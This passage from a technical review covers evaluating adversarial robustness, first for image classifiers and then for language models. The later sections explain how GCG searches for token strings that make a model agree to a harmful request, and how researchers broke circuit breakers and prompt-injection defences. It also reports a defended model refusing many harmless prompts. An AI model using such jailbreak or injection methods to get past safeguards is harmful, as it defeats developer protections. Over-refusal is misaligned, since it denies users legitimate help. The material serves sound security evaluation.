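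The norms show that the loss is not saturated on typical images, but the finite differences show much less. An image for this network normally has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the slope along a random direction is typically the norm divided by the square root of that number, or about 0.004. The disagreement is at least as large as the slope, so a computed gradient of exactly zero might have matched the finite differences just as well. The check also used a gradient computed as if the filters did nothing, while the strongest attack differentiated through them.

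The filters are random, so the attack averages several gradients at each step. Another of their experiments varied how many. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy under PGD was 57.6% with 5 gradients, 44.4% with 10 and 38.6% with 20. The main results use 5 gradients and give 56.7% for this network, which is at least 18 points too high. An attacker could also run all four filters and compute the average exactly. Neither the norms nor the finite differences revealed that the reported accuracy was too high.

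### Comparing one attack with another

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur when an attack has good gradients, though they warn that the list may not cover every case of masking. The first is a one-step attack, such as FGSM, succeeding more often than an iterative one, such as PGD. PGD can find any adversarial example that FGSM can, so if FGSM succeeds on more images, PGD has probably got stuck. PGD also does worse when its steps are too short to use the whole perturbation budget, even if the gradient is good. If the gradient is zero, both attacks fail equally, so comparing them does not reveal the problem.

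Gomes also proposes looking for the opposite result, in which an iterative attack succeeds far more often than FGSM. One network trained on FGSM examples had 71.0% accuracy without an attack, 88.5% under FGSM at 16/255 and 0% under PGD. But an undefended ResNet-18 also had 43.0% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 and 0% under PGD, so a large difference can arise without masking.

A stronger attack can also do less damage when its loss differs from what the evaluator measures. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked an object detector built from spiking neurons, which communicate in all-or-nothing pulses. Their attack lowers the total confidence of the detections. Ten steps of PGD reduced the detector's accuracy by 92.0%, but 100 steps of automatic PGD reduced it by only 89.4%. They argue that the gradients are informative, partly because longer attacks removed more detections, as attacks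 using this loss should.

That explains this comparison well enough, but another of their results does suggest that the attack was failing. Ten-step PGD removed 75.4% of the detections at a budget of 2/255 but only 29.0% at 8/255, even though the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does.

The next test is whether a black-box attack, which does not use the model's weights, beats a white-box attack. RobustBench flags an evaluation if Square Attack finds a lower accuracy than AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. The absence of a flag is weak evidence that the gradient-based attacks worked, because the black-box attack may have failed too. Gomes tested a network trained with adversarial interpolation and measured 73.5% accuracy under PGD and 73.0% under SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, but AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.0%. Saturation can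 also defeat a method like SPSA if the method compares values of the saturated loss instead of logits.

Transfer attacks are weaker still. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot refute a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. One defence they studied, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so tiny changes to the image make the output jump. Its inventors had tested it with transfer attacks and claimed 13.1% robust accuracy, or 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image and reduced these figures to 0% and 0.16%.

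Random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. This test detects only severe failures. In a linear model with 3,072 inputs and equal-sized weights, the best of 100,000 random perturbations typically changes the logit gap by less than 5% of the change that one sign step produces.

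The test can also raise a false alarm if the model's predictions are random. Tramèr and colleagues tried a few thousand random perturbations per image on an MNIST classifier and reduced its accuracy to below 50%. They then found that the classifier got unaltered images wrong 5% to 10% of the time because of its randomness, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

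The fourth comparison runs the attack with growing budgets. True robust accuracy can never rise with the budget, and a much larger budget should lower it noticeably. In Gomes's tests, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy under PGD from 29.5% to 8.0% for a network trained on PGD examples, but only from 73.5% to 70.0% for one trained with adversarial interpolation. Accuracy can also stay flat over a range of budgets without the attack having failed, as probably happened for some of the ballot classifiers at small budgets.

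### Attacks with no limit

The last comparison has the strongest reasoning behind it. With no limit on changes to the image, as in the ballot study's test at full budget, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so an attack that leaves accuracy above zero must have failed.

A budget of 0.5 already limits robust accuracy, because an attack can turn every image into the grey square that Mądry and colleagues describe. The model gives that square a single label, so only images of one class can be classified correctly under this attack. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy is at most 10%.

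Verma and Swami had reported nearly 40% accuracy at this budget for a 2019 defence based on error-correcting codes. They cited the curve as crucial evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell rapidly as the budget grew. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite, because accuracy stopped falling while it was still far above what is possible.

The defence trains several networks, each to answer a different yes-or-no question about the class, and picks the class whose expected answers best match theirs. Its code passed each network's output through a sigmoid, which maps it to between 0 and 1, then took a logarithm and applied a softmax. The cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this sequence of operations was numerically unstable. A sigmoid with output s has a slope of s(1 − s), which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic once the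 sigmoid's input exceeds about 17.

They removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm and used Carlini and Wagner's logit loss. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell below 20%, compared with the 57% reported in the original paper. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes five times and counted the attack as successful if it succeeded at any point, which brought accuracy below 5%.

Reaching 0% accuracy with an unlimited perturbation budget is weak evidence that an attack works at smaller budgets, because the attack may escape a masked region only after moving far from the image. In Gomes's tests, a network trained with feature scattering fell to 0% accuracy when the budget was unlimited. At a budget of 8/255, however, PGD left its accuracy at 67.5%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 39.0%.

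The test can also raise a false alarm. *Indicators of Attack Failure* ran unlimited automatic PGD on ten images for each of six published robust models. The attack failed on at least two images for every model, and the paper calls all six evaluations unreliable. Gomes tested what appear to be three of the same models using plain PGD without projection, and accuracy fell to 0%. At 8/255, the accuracies of these three models were only 2 to 4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Automatic PGD may have failed because its long first step sends pixels straight to their extremes when the budget is unlimited. That would be a fault in the unlimited attack and need not affect the result at 8/255.

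### Replacing the gradient

An evaluator can also keep the attack but replace its gradient with random noise. If the attack does just as well, the original gradient contained no useful information. The comparison needs a perturbation budget at which a working attack would lower the model's accuracy, because noise and a good gradient both fail on a robust model. The test also misses gradients that are only partly useful. PGD lowered the feature-scattering network's accuracy from 87.0% to 67.5%, probably much further than noise would, but still overestimated its robust accuracy by 28 points.

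Repeating an attack with a smoother gradient tests whether the original gradient made it fail. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Keep It Real* for defences that compress and reconstruct each image before classifying it. In one attack, they computed the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. In another, they trained a separate network to imitate the compression and used that network's gradient. For compression models with an adjustable level of realism, they also used the gradient from a different realism setting.

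Compression that produced realistic images was harder to attack. At 8/255, a ResNet-50 with one such model kept 21.2% accuracy under the most effective attack, compared with 8.6% when the same model was set to produce less realistic images. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism gives some inherent robustness and that gradient masking does not explain it. But their attacks use ten PGD steps by default, which may be too few. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, one ensemble kept 48% accuracy after ten steps and 0% after a hundred.

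### Making the diagnosis systematic

Gomes tested five metrics for measuring the degree of masking without running a computationally heavy attack. The two that worked best compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. One compares the perturbations found by FGSM and PGD, and the other compares successive PGD iterations. The accuracies are for CIFAR-10 test images at a perturbation size of 8/255.

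| Training method | FGSM against PGD | Successive iterations | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples, 8/255 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| Feature scattering | 0.48 | 0.31 | 67.5% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 0.45 | 0.30 | 73.5% | 39.0% |
| Clipped weight gradients | 0.12 | 0.06 | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| FGSM examples, 16/255 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
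| Ordinary, 100 epochs | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The defended networks with misleading gradients score lower than the PGD-trained one, but the ordinary network scores lowest, and PGD breaks it completely. A low score therefore indicates a strongly curved loss surface, which is suspicious only if the model also appears robust. Gomes adds that scores depend on the architecture, so each architecture needs its own robust reference model. The metrics also fail to detect saturation. On the scaled two-pixel classifier in 32-bit arithmetic, FGSM and PGD both change only the second pixel, so their similarity is 1, the maximum, although both attacks fail.

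*Indicators of Attack Failure* uses six automatic tests instead, each of which raises an alarm if its condition holds:

- The gradient is zero, or the software cannot compute it.
- The loss changes by an average of 10% or more at random points within 0.001 of the image.
- The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that the model gets right.
- At least 1% of the attack's total progress on the loss came in its last ten steps.
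- The result fools the substitute model that the attack used, but not the target.
- An unlimited attack fails.

The third condition is a programming error, and the paper reports it in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries, including Torchattacks. The table shows the results for seven defences, each evaluated on 100 test images. No test indicated a failed attack on an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one, whose accuracies under PGD were 0% and 48% respectively.

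| Defence | Alarms in the original evaluation | Original accuracy | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradient, unlimited attack | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable loss, discarded success, late progress, unlimited attack | 67% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Unstable loss, discarded success, late progress | 32% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Late progress, unlimited attack | 48% | 0% |
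| Detector based on local changes | Late progress, unlimited attack | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Failed transfer | 74% | 1% |
| Detector with a rejection class | Late progress, unlimited attack | 75% | 3% |

The tests caught all of these faulty evaluations, but most of the defences were chosen because earlier work had already shown the faults. After the repairs, the tests still flagged two problems for k-winners-take-all. They were correct to do so, since Tramèr and colleagues had attacked such networks and reduced their accuracy to almost 0%.

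Defensive distillation shows why no single test is enough. The test for late progress gave a score of exactly zero, the same score as a fully converged attack, because the saturated loss never changed. The zero-gradient test detected the problem, but partial rounding can go undetected by all six tests. On the scaled two-pixel classifier, the gradient has one nonzero entry, the computed loss is constant, and an unlimited attack succeeds by raising the second pixel alone. PGD still misses the adversarial example at (0.5, 0.4), which is within its budget of 0.1. Random search would find an adversarial example here, because the model misclassifies about 1% of the allowed images, but it would be unlikely to find one in images with thousands of pixels.

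### An order for the tests

*Indicators of Attack Failure* recommends checking the gradient on a few images before running the full attack, which is pointless if the gradient is broken. The procedure below follows that order and adds checks for saturation. After any repair, the evaluator should repeat the earlier steps.

1. On a small sample, record the logit gaps and the number of zero gradient entries. If gaps exceed about 17 or whole gradients are zero, rescale the logits or use a logit loss.
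2. Compare the gradient of the logit gap with finite differences at several distances, including some close to the budget. If they disagree, replace the faulty component's gradient with a smooth approximation, or average the gradient over nearby points.
3. If the model is random, average more gradients per step until accuracy stops falling.
4. Run PGD for at least 100 steps from several starting points, with cross-entropy and a logit loss, and target each wrong class where that is practical. Count any success along the way, and check that the gap falls and then levels off.
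5. Remove the budget and confirm that accuracy reaches zero. Then plot accuracy against the budget and look for rises or implausibly flat stretches.
6. Run a gradient-free attack and a transfer attack, using the undefended part of the model as the substitute if there is one. If either breaks images that PGD missed, go back to the loss and the gradient.
7. Design an attack for this particular model, aimed at the components that its robustness seems to depend on.

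Dividing the logits by a constant is also a useful test, because it changes no prediction. Tramèr and colleagues tried it on a classifier whose largest logit was near 0 and whose others were near −200. Accuracy under attack fell from 24% to 18%, which showed that the loss was part of the problem. The rest of the drop came from step 7. The classifier compares an image's internal features with a fixed target for each class, and an attack that moved the features directly towards a wrong class's target reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%.

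Step 7 is the hardest to automate. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, although almost all of the papers proposing those defences had included adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on every defence.

A model that passes every step may still not be robust. The comparisons reveal a failure only when one attack finds adversarial examples that another misses. They cannot reveal it when every attack misses the same ones, as AutoAttack's components mostly did on Boytsov and colleagues' ensembles. *Indicators of Attack Failure* compares its tests to software testing, which can find known kinds of fault but cannot show that a program has none.

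## Gradient-based attacks on language models

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker cannot change a token by a small amount such as 8/255 and has to replace it with a different one. The attacker's aim also usually differs from that of an image attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a harmful reply that the developer trained the model not to give. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes.

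### How a gradient guides a search over text

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which many later evaluations use. It adds a short string of tokens to a request and searches for a string that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing. The attacker fixes a target opening, t_1 to t_H, and lowers its cross-entropy loss:

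L = −Σ_j log p(t_j | prompt, t_1 … t_{j−1})

Zou and colleagues found that a model that starts by agreeing tends to go on and answer the request.

To get a gradient, GCG represents each token as a list with one entry per vocabulary token, which is 1 for the token in use and 0 for all the others. The gradient g with respect to this list has an entry for every possible replacement, and it gives a linear estimate of what replacing token u with token v would do:

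L(v) − L(u) ≈ g_v − g_u

At each position, GCG shortlists the tokens with the lowest gradient entries. It then samples swaps from the shortlists, runs the model to compute the true loss for each, and keeps the best one. The shortlist depends only on the order of the entries, so in exact arithmetic, making the gradient 10²⁰ times smaller would not change the search, just as it would not change the sign step.

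### Saturation under a target-reply loss

Each target token's contribution to the gradient has a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A model that is about to refuse gives a low probability to a response opening that agrees to the request, so the factor starts near 1, as in a targeted attack on a classifier.

Suppose the target has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.99. Their factors, 1 − p, are 0.999, 0.1 and 0.01, and the first token accounts for 6.91 of the total loss of 7.02. The other two tokens are close to saturation, but this doesn't hinder the attack, because the gradient concentrates on the token that still has a low probability.

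A confident refusal does not by itself make the gradient of this loss small, though a network could still have small gradients if its logits barely changed with the input.

### A token swap is a long step

The main weakness of the gradient is that it describes tiny changes, while a swap replaces the whole token. Inside the model, each token is a point in a space of many dimensions, called its embedding. Suppose the loss is 5, and moving a fraction s of the way from the current token towards candidate A or B changes it to

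A: 5 − 2s + 4s²

B: 5 + s − 3s²

The gradient predicts a loss of 3 for a full swap to A and 6 for a full swap to B. The true losses are 7 and 3, so ranking the tokens by gradient puts the wrong one first. An attacker who could stop a quarter of the way to A would lower the loss to 4.75, but no token corresponds to that point. GCG would reject A after computing its true loss, but it might never try B, because B's gradient entry is too high for the shortlist.

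Switching to a logit loss would not fix this. When the target is improbable, log p is roughly the target's logit minus the largest logit, so the attack already optimizes something close to a logit difference.

*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) describes the same weakness, calling the gradient "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a token swap. *GlitchMiner* (2024) notes that the linear estimate is most accurate for tokens close to the current one, and that GCG makes up for the estimate's errors by testing large batches of swaps. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient with a prediction that takes less compute. The prediction need not be exact, because the attack still uses the true loss to choose which swap to keep.

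It is less clear how much the gradient helps. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) tested language models that look for security flaws in code. Tokens chosen by GCG and placed in a code comment hid the flaw in 91.5% of cases, compared with 13.2% for random tokens of the same length. The paper attributes the difference to the gradient, but GCG also tries many candidates and keeps the best, while the random tokens involved no search. A fairer baseline would shortlist candidates at random and compute the true loss for as many of them as GCG does.

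In Zou and colleagues' comparison, success depended heavily on the search method. An older method, AutoPrompt, uses the same kind of gradient as GCG but chooses in advance which position to change at each step. With the same batch size, AutoPrompt made Vicuna-7B produce the exact target string in 25% of cases, compared with 88% for GCG. PEZ and GBDA, which rely more heavily on continuous optimisation, never succeeded.

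### When saturation could return

An attacker might try to make a refusal less likely without choosing a reply to replace it. The loss for this attack is untargeted, so it can saturate as it does for a classifier. If the model gives the refusal's first token a probability p of 0.999999, the factor 1 − p in the gradient is 10⁻⁶, and rounding could change the ranking of the gradient entries.

Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the numbers just below 1 are 1/256 apart. A probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. With two possible tokens, this happens at a logit gap of 6.2, versus about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic. Software can avoid this by converting the logits to 32 bits before the softmax. Rounding can also make two swaps look equally good when their losses differ slightly, because bfloat16 losses between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart.

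The loss also saturates once the model is nearly certain to produce the target opening, even though it may still refuse in the next sentence. The gradient would then give little help, and the attacker would need a longer or different target.

Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, compared gradients in ordinary language models, which write one token after another, with those in diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked reply and fill it in over many passes. They measured the gradients in an untargeted attack that added at most eight tokens to quiz questions and tried to raise the loss on the correct answer.

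| Model | Type | Mean gradient norm | Largest fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 2,100 | −0.02 (a rise) |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Ordinary | 427 | 0.44 |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 1,472 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 1,627 | 0.25 |

Yadav and colleagues attribute the diffusion models' resistance to inconsistent gradient directions rather than vanishing gradients. Each attack step computes the gradient for one randomly chosen set of masked tokens, and a different set can give a very different direction. During the attack, the loss climbed steadily on the ordinary models but swung up and down on the diffusion models.

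The gradient norms support this, but their mean could hide small gradients on the few questions that the attack had to turn into errors. LLaDA answered only 18.5% of the quiz questions correctly without an attack, and the loss on the correct answer is not saturated when the model gets a question wrong. The low starting accuracy also left little room for the attack to lower it.

Yadav and colleagues computed the gradient from one sample per step, and they claim resistance only to short attacks of this kind. The obvious next attack would average the gradient over many runs, as Athalye and colleagues do to attack random defences. Yadav and colleagues also cite an attack designed for diffusion models that jailbreaks those models nearly every time.

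### Failed attacks on vulnerable models

A month before GCG appeared, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two earlier attacks. The stronger one, ARCA, could change up to 30 tokens to make a model produce toxic words. When those tokens came after the question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, 61% on a chat version of LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, which had safety training. A reader could have concluded from the low rate on Vicuna that the safety training worked.

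Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on cases where they knew an adversarial prompt existed. The attacks still failed to find one, so their failure on Vicuna was not evidence that the model was robust. The GCG attack soon reached an 88% success rate on Vicuna, which confirmed this, although the two papers used different tasks.

Another of their experiments suggests that the obstacle is the discrete input, though they did not measure gradient norms. Models that accept both images and text were easy to attack through the image, which an attacker can change in small steps. These models contained similar, though not identical, language models.

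GCG's success rate varies widely between papers. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published figures for the same model, Llama-2-7B, and the same collection of harmful requests: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. It suggests that the randomness of the search is the likely reason. With this much variation, a single GCG result is weak evidence of how a model would fare in the worst case. Yet *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, describes GCG as a test under worst-case assumptions. The attack succeeded against this defence 37.02% of the time, compared with 38.46% for an earlier one. Both figures are lower bounds on vulnerability, and a better search could easily change the small difference between them.

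### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal representations when it starts producing harmful text. The paper claimed robustness to attacks absent from its training, including embedding attacks, in which an attacker with the weights changes the tokens' embeddings directly, without keeping to real text. These attacks can take small steps, so they avoid the problem of the large jumps in embedding space that token swaps make.

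The original embedding attacks succeeded 15.7% and 9.6% of the time on the two defended models. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised both figures to 100%. They replaced plain gradient steps with signed steps, used a different starting point, and examined more of the model's replies.

This resembles the image attacks that failed because they used the raw gradient, but it does not prove that the gradients were small. Schwinn and Geisler report that the attack was sensitive to its learning rate, which could result from a tiny gradient, a very large one or a sharply curved loss surface. They give no gradient norms. Loss saturation is an unlikely cause, because the target reply should be improbable at the start. The new starting point and the additional replies may also explain part of the increase.

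Schwinn and Geisler thank the defence's developers for their help. The developers had claimed only that the defence made jailbreaks harder, not that it eliminated them.

The blog post *Breaking Circuit Breakers* found a different weakness. All the attacks in the original evaluation tried to force a particular reply, and changing that reply was enough to get past the defence. This shows that the original target was poorly chosen, but it is not evidence about the size of the gradient. The post also reports that the defended model refused 38.5% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark, up from 4%, so some of its resistance may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

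In the discussion of *breaking circuit breakers*, a commenter objected that the authors had chosen and tested the target on the same single example. The authors answered that the weakness was easy to find, since they had needed only four attempts. The commenter still wanted to know how much more work the defence creates for an attacker, which one example cannot show. The authors called circuit breakers a major step forward.

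### Stronger attacks without gradients

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including circuit breakers. For most defences, at least one attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites prompts, or human participants.

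Many of the low attack success rates originally reported did not come from failed gradient attacks. For example, the 2% rate reported for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, came from a weak test that used a fixed set of prompts. Nasr and colleagues' search raised the rate to 96%.

Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector, is a clearer example of a gradient attack making a defense look stronger than it is. Its developers tested it with GCG and reported that it missed almost no injections. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to get past the detector and switch the model to a task the attacker chose. The model then performed that task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. The successful prompt they show redefines the task in ordinary English. GCG changes one token at a time and usually produces gibberish, so it would be unlikely to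 find such a prompt even with a perfect gradient.

A reinforcement learning attack that used only text also broke the circuit breakers defence in 100% of cases. This shows that the defence was vulnerable to real prompts, but it doesn't explain why earlier attacks had failed. Against RPO, a defence that adds a protective prompt, a gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%, so masked gradients evidently did not protect RPO.

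Nasr and colleagues measured success rates and did not test whether small or masked gradients had caused the earlier failures. They call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" because the space of prompts is large and discrete, and a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. These attacks also require a lot of computation, as a standard GCG run takes 500 steps with 512 model queries each, or 256,000 queries for one short string. On a subset of the defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded every time.

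### Why text evaluations are hard to check

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, carry out and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. They describe discrete prompt optimisation as "close to random search". An image attack succeeds if the label changes, but a jailbreak succeeds only if the reply is harmful, and evaluators often use another language model to judge that. The judge can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to fool it too. Companies also update their models without announcement, so a result may not be repeatable.

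Some checks for image attacks have no direct equivalent for jailbreaks. Jailbreaks usually have no perturbation budget, so an evaluator cannot plot accuracy against the budget or confirm that an unlimited attack always succeeds. A useful substitute is Carlini and colleagues' test, which runs attacks on cases where a successful adversarial prompt is known to exist.

Rando and colleagues also consider two arguments against their pessimism. Newer models are harder to jailbreak than older ones, and researchers may be struggling because they have moved from artificial problems to real ones. They accept that average behaviour may have improved but see little progress in the worst case. They recommend studying narrower problems with formal definitions, as researchers did with norm-bounded changes to images. Nicholas Carlini is an author of this paper, the GCG paper and both evaluations with Nasr,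 so these assessments are not independent of one another. Schwinn and Geisler reached their result on circuit breakers separately.
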